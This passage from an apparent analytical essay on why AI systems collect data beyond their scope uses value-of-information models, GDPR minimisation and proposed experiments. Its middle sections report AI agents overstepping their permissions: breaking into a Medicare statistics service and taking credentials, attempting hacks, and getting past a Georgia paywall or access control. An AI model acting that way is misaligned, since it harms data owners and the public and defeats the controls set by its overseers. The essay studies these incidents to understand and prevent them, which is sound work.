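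Feng and colleagues' results on the shop tasks also depended partly on the simulated customer. When a different model played the customer, success with all seven tools rose from 58% to 66%, which removed any sign that extra tools distract the agent. But leaving out a necessary tool did about as much harm as before, reducing success to 21%. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, language models played the doctor and the patient, and a third judged when there was enough information to make a diagnosis. A stronger diagnostic model might need fewer questions, so the right stopping point depends partly on the judge. De Lima and Yang used an even simpler simulated interviewee, with a virtual coin toss deciding whether it held each view.

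The small number of tasks in Ask2Decide makes the smaller differences the least certain. The 95% interval for the share of useful facts that GPT-6.1 Sol uncovered runs from 42% to 63%, and the interval for twins runs from 30% to 53%, so with one run of each task, the size of its preference for useful facts is quite uncertain. The effect of giving the models all the facts is much larger and appeared in all four models.

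The results may also not hold for the most capable systems. Liu and colleagues' main medical results come from a model with 3 billion parameters, and Dong and colleagues used models from 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol made the best first plans in Ask2Decide and had the largest gap between useful facts and twins. This suggests that judgement may improve with capability, but four models are too few to establish a trend. None of the experiments offered an agent information it wasn't allowed to have, so they can't explain the cases in which agents have exceeded their permissions.

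## Does the incentive explain collection beyond its intended scope?

Good's theorem doesn't by itself predict that a system will gather data outside its scope. The prediction needs four more premises about a particular system and a particular source:

1. The system chooses its own sources and can reach this one.
2. What it finds there might change its output.
3. The expected gain is greater than the cost the system itself bears.
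4. No constraint stops it, such as a blocked connection or a penalty in its objective for leaving the scope.

The first premise is false of a model fitted to a fixed dataset, and the second is false of a weather forecaster offered a table of shoe sizes. Tarsney's result that agents with random goals tend to want free information doesn't establish the third or fourth premise, because it assumes that the information is free and available to the agent.

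The third premise is harder to meet than it looks, because the gain is only what the source adds to the data the system may already use. Suppose the pump's previous owner has a private service record that shows for certain whether the pump is faulty, and the operator has no permission to read it. The record's value depends on how many free readings the operator can take from the 80% lamp:

| Free readings of the lamp | Value of the private record |
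|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 1.5 |

Plentiful permitted data weakens the incentive to take forbidden data when either could be used to answer the same question. The incentive is strongest when all of a system's permitted sources have failed. The exception is forbidden data that is useful only in combination with the permitted data.

### Costs that fall on somebody else

In the theorem, harm to other people is a cost only if the agent's utilities include it, so a stranger's medical file can be cost-free information to an agent whose utilities leave that harm out.

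Suppose that reading the service record takes effort worth 1 to the operator and does harm worth 12 to the previous owner, because the record also contains trade secrets. If the operator has one free reading of the lamp, the record is worth 9.2 to it. An operator that considers only its own interests will read the record, because it gains 8.2, although the two of them together lose 3.8. If its objective counted 70% of the owner's loss, it would leave the record alone. A designer therefore doesn't have to measure such a loss exactly to prevent this harm, but an objective that omits the loss treats it as zero.

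A developer gathering data in bulk will collect more if it doesn't bear the full cost of each record. If loss falls with data as in the 2022 language-model fit, where β is 0.28, a developer that bears a tenth of the cost will collect about six times as much as one that bears all of it. The extra records improve the model, so the developer's own accounts show no problem.

Laws and bad publicity penalize the company for some of these harms, but they don't automatically change what its agent does. A fine that arrives a year later can't influence an agent during a search unless somebody has already built a penalty into its objective, training or instructions. A company may therefore not want data that its agent has an incentive to fetch.

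### A question about skin medicines

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public parts of a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. OpenAI acknowledged in a public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation.

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's account of the incident. OpenAI trains and tests its models on a broad collection of research questions, which they are supposed to answer from published statistics. An experimental internal model, which did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, was asked how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figure. It then gained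 access that OpenAI had not authorised, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

OpenAI discovered the activity in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government set up a task force to investigate the breach and consider whether it involved a crime. All this work resulted from the model looking up one number, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model's score for the task included any of it.

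The model took much more than the figure it needed, possibly because information about where a number might be also helps an agent find it. OpenAI says the model examined the service's technical information and source code while still looking for the answer to the original question. The company has an interest in this explanation, since a model that collects credentials for their own sake would be more alarming.

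Outside evidence about similar agents supports it, though. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published by the research organisation Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) analysed tens of thousands of requests that AI agents had apparently sent through a public web-security service. Much of the activity seemed to come from agents answering ordinary research questions. In March, for example, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested them directly, and tried more elaborate methods only as simpler ones failed.

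Three times in May and June, agents that couldn't get the data by normal means tried to break into the provider's website. The targets were a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues link the last two to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They found no sign that any of the attempts succeeded, but their records are incomplete and don't cover the Medicare service.

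A week later, a follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), described similar behaviour towards many more government sites, including two more failed attempts to break in. The agents appeared to be seeking publicly available data, and the researchers found no case in which the agents had accessed anything else.

### Voter counts from Georgia

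Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models, including working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access control. Anthropic confirmed on 25 October that one such case involved the US state of Georgia, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall*.

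Anthropic was using Claude internally to collect public data for a statistics project. Without instructions to do so, Claude gained access to a state dashboard and retrieved aggregate counts drawn from voter data. Both Anthropic and the state told CBS News that Claude did not take individual voters' records or enter the voter registration system (*Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say*).

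Reports conflict about whether Claude avoided a payment. Anthropic said the information was normally available for a fee, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* reports that state officials confirmed this. But Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that officials dispute it and that the secretary of state's office said the data was available on its free public Data Hub.

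Whether this was collection creep depends partly on whether the counts were free to everyone. If they were, Claude collected the kind of data it was supposed to collect, and only a step it took to get them was unexpected. If there was a fee, the data was still within the project's scope, but the way Claude obtained it was not, and the state bore a small cost that the project didn't count.

In both cases the agent sought data for an assigned task. Neither company describes an agent that gathered data on unrelated subjects or came back for more after finishing. An agent that accumulated data open-endedly would probably do both. Claude retrieved totals, which also fits a limited aim, but this is weak evidence if the dashboard contained nothing else.

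### Why the agents didn't give up

The value of information explains why the agents had an incentive to get the data. A question about spending on skin medicines has one right answer, and a model that can't find the figure has to guess or report failure. Whether it also has an incentive to use a forbidden source depends on how its designers score an honest report of failure.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and an honest report of failure earns r. The agent has used up its permitted sources, but a forbidden one has a probability p of supplying the answer. If that source fails too, the agent can still report failure. Trying the forbidden source is therefore worth

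p × (1 − r),

before any costs. If p is 0.2, this is 0.2 when failure earns nothing and 0.04 when it earns 0.8. Rewarding honesty about failure shrinks the incentive, but if trying costs the agent nothing, some incentive remains for any r below 1. A penalty can remove the rest. If the designers catch half of all such attempts and subtract 0.5 for each, the expected penalty is 0.25, which outweighs the gain in both cases.

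This calculation could apply to OpenAI's agent, which was working on a task from a training and evaluation exercise. It fits the Georgia case less well, because Claude was doing ordinary work for the company and may not have been scored. Claude's behaviour probably came from habits learned in earlier training.

### Persistence as a trained habit

Training that rewards finished tasks can teach an agent to keep trying when something blocks it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task in the intended way, it looks for another way rather than giving up.

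Some of the other cases in Anthropic's report support this explanation, because they have little to do with gathering data. In one evaluation, a university's online analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview completed its calculations by running commands on the university's server. In others, Claude models submitted real forms that they should not have, which an incentive to gather information doesn't explain. However, some of these submissions seem to have been mistakes rather than persistence. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step, but submitted the form expecting another confirmation page.

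The timing of the activity that Cable and colleagues found is also suggestive. In November 2025 the agents may only have been looking things up. By March they were finding ways around access limits, and by May and June they were attempting break-ins. The researchers think this is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but does not prove it. The November evidence is weaker and may come from different agents.

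Experiments on how language models seek information support the same conclusion. In Ask2Decide, models that could question an operator without penalty still failed to discover about half or more of the useful facts. A strong general incentive to gather information should have produced more questions. Current agents may be bad at noticing what information they lack, but persistent in pursuing it once a task specifies what is missing. The comparison is loose, though, because the models and settings differed.

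Persistence and the value of information overlap as explanations. If developers reward a model for right answers, training will favour persistence in situations where the missing data is valuable. The habit may carry over to situations where the data no longer matters, or where the harm of getting it far exceeds the benefit. An agent that calculated the value of each observation, and whose objective included those harms, would stop in both cases.

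### Storage, later uses and new purposes

An organisation's data might also outgrow its original scope for more mundane reasons. For example, keeping records can be cheaper than deciding which to delete. If storing a record costs a tenth of a cent per year and reviewing it takes 5 cents of staff time, the company can store it for 50 years for the price of one review, so useless records will pile up next to useful ones. But cheap storage doesn't explain why an agent would go to such lengths to get one figure.

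A company may also keep data in case it becomes useful later. This is value-of-information reasoning applied to decisions that nobody has specified yet, and it has a limit. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a question for which fresh records would be worth 100. The records' usefulness halves every two years, and storing them costs 0.1 per year. After t years, the expected benefit of keeping them for another year is

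0.01 × 100 × 2^(−t/2),

which falls below the cost of storage after about 6.6 years. If storage became ten times cheaper, the company should keep the records for about 13.3 years, only twice as long. A company that reasons like this will have a deletion date, and one that never deletes anything is more likely to be acting out of inertia.

An organisation can also find new purposes for data it already has. *The concept of function creep* (2021), by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, examines this and defines function creep as an imperceptibly transformative, and therefore contestable, change in a data-processing system's proper activity. On this definition, function creep differs from ordinary innovation because people don't sufficiently acknowledge that the system's role has changed, so they never properly debate it.

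Function creep doesn't require new data. The weather company might gather phone locations to forecast showers and later use the same locations to tell shopkeepers how many people walk past. But the new purpose can lead to more collection, because once shopkeepers are paying, the company has a reason to record locations every minute instead of every hour. The value of information explains the more frequent recording, but only because somebody decided to sell the results. If the company had approved the change openly, this wouldn't be collection creep, but it could still be function creep if nobody had recognised how much the service had changed.

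A pipeline can grow even without a new purpose or a plan for later use, because the selection loop keeps any source that lowers the validation loss as long as there are candidates to test.

### Data minimisation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. This principle, called data minimisation, is stricter than a rule against gathering worthless data. If phone locations improve the shower forecast by a tiny amount, they have value, but it would be hard to argue that the forecast needs them. The word "adequate" also sets a minimum, since an organisation can have too little data to serve its purpose.

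Purpose limitation requires an organisation to specify its purposes when it collects personal data, and bars it from later processing the data in ways incompatible with them. Storage limitation bars it from keeping data that identifies people for longer than those purposes require. The law makes exceptions for research, statistics and archiving in the public interest, but hoping to find a use for the data one day does not count as a specified purpose. Breaking either principle can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This shifts some of the burden of excessive collection from the people whose data is collected to the organisation that collects it.

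Data minimisation would be a poor safeguard against the Medicare and Georgia incidents, because statistics that identify nobody are not personal data. The main problem was how the agents got access, so rules on unauthorised access are more relevant.

It is also hard to decide how much data is "necessary" for a learning system, since more data often brings some further improvement. Divya Shanmugam and colleagues propose a way to decide in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2022). Their method estimates the learning curve during collection and uses it as a stopping rule:

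1. Collect some data and measure the system's performance.
2. Fit a curve that relates performance to the amount of data.
3. Use the curve to predict how much more data would help.
4. Stop if the predicted improvement is too small. Otherwise, collect more and fit the curve again.

For example, suppose a system's reducible loss is 0.1 after 10,000 records and falls with β = 0.28. Another 10,000 records would lower the loss by about 0.018. After 140,000 records, the next 10,000 would lower it by only about 0.0009. If a company had agreed to stop collecting when another 10,000 records would lower the loss by less than 0.001, it would stop at 140,000.

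In practice, the company has to estimate the curve from the data it has so far. Shanmugam and colleagues use a curve made of several power laws joined together, because performance can improve at different rates in different phases of collection. They found that many other types of curve systematically overestimate the benefit of more data. This is another possible cause of excessive collection, since a developer who is willing to stop at the right point may still expect too much from the next batch.

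People still have to choose the method's threshold and measure of performance. A company that sets the threshold close to zero can justify collecting almost anything. If a company measures only average accuracy, it may stop collecting before it has enough data about a small group of users, because their results barely affect the average.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

These explanations make different predictions about how collection responds to price, which data it targets, and when it stops.

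| Explanation | If data becomes more expensive | Which data | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The system takes less | Facts that might change its output | When no further observation is worth its price |
| Trained persistence | Little changes until the budget runs out | Whatever the task seems to need | When the task is finished or the agent gives up |
| Cheap storage | The organisation keeps less if storage is what costs more | Whatever it already has | When storing costs more than reviewing |
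| Possible later uses | The organisation keeps less, for a shorter time | Records that could answer many questions | When the records are too old to be useful |
| New purposes | It depends on what the new purpose earns | Data that serves the new purpose | When the new purposes have enough data |

The response to price is the least useful of the three observations by itself, because most of the explanations predict some response. A more precise test is whether an agent will pay less for out-of-scope data as it gets more permitted data. An operator acting on the value of information would pay up to 9.2 for the private service record with one free reading of the lamp, but no more than 1.5 with seven. A merely persistent agent might pay the same in both cases.

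The agent also has to bear the price and be unable to avoid it. If Georgia did charge a fee, it had no effect on Claude's collection, but this doesn't show Claude was insensitive to prices. Claude may have had no reason to treat the company's money as its own, and it found a way to get the data without paying.

Researchers could test the other predictions on simulated websites, where an agent can't harm anyone. One experiment would adapt the matched facts from Ask2Decide by putting two similar facts behind the same restriction. Only one of the facts could change the agent's answer, so an agent acting on the value of information should try to get that one much more often. The other fact would have to be irrelevant whatever its value, so that a sensible agent had no reason to check it.

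In another experiment, researchers could give the agent the answer from a permitted source while it was still trying to get past a restriction. If it wanted the data only for the task, it should stop. If it kept trying, that would suggest either a habit of persistence or an interest in the data beyond the task. To distinguish these, researchers could replace the missing data with a different obstacle, such as a broken form. An agent that worked around both obstacles equally often would probably be persistent in general, rather than especially interested in information.

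OpenAI and Anthropic could also learn a lot from records they may already have. Logs of the Medicare incident might show whether the model stopped its other searches once it had a usable figure. The companies could count how often their agents met a restriction and stopped. Incident reports describe agents that carried on, so they don't show whether agents do so in one blocked task out of ten or one out of 100,000.

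The best evidence of why an organisation collects data may be whether it keeps collecting data that is no longer useful. In the earlier example, the weather company's phone data no longer justified its cost once the radar feed arrived. If the company were collecting phone locations only to improve the forecast, it would stop. If it continued, an investigator should ask who else was using the data, or whether anyone had checked that it was still needed.
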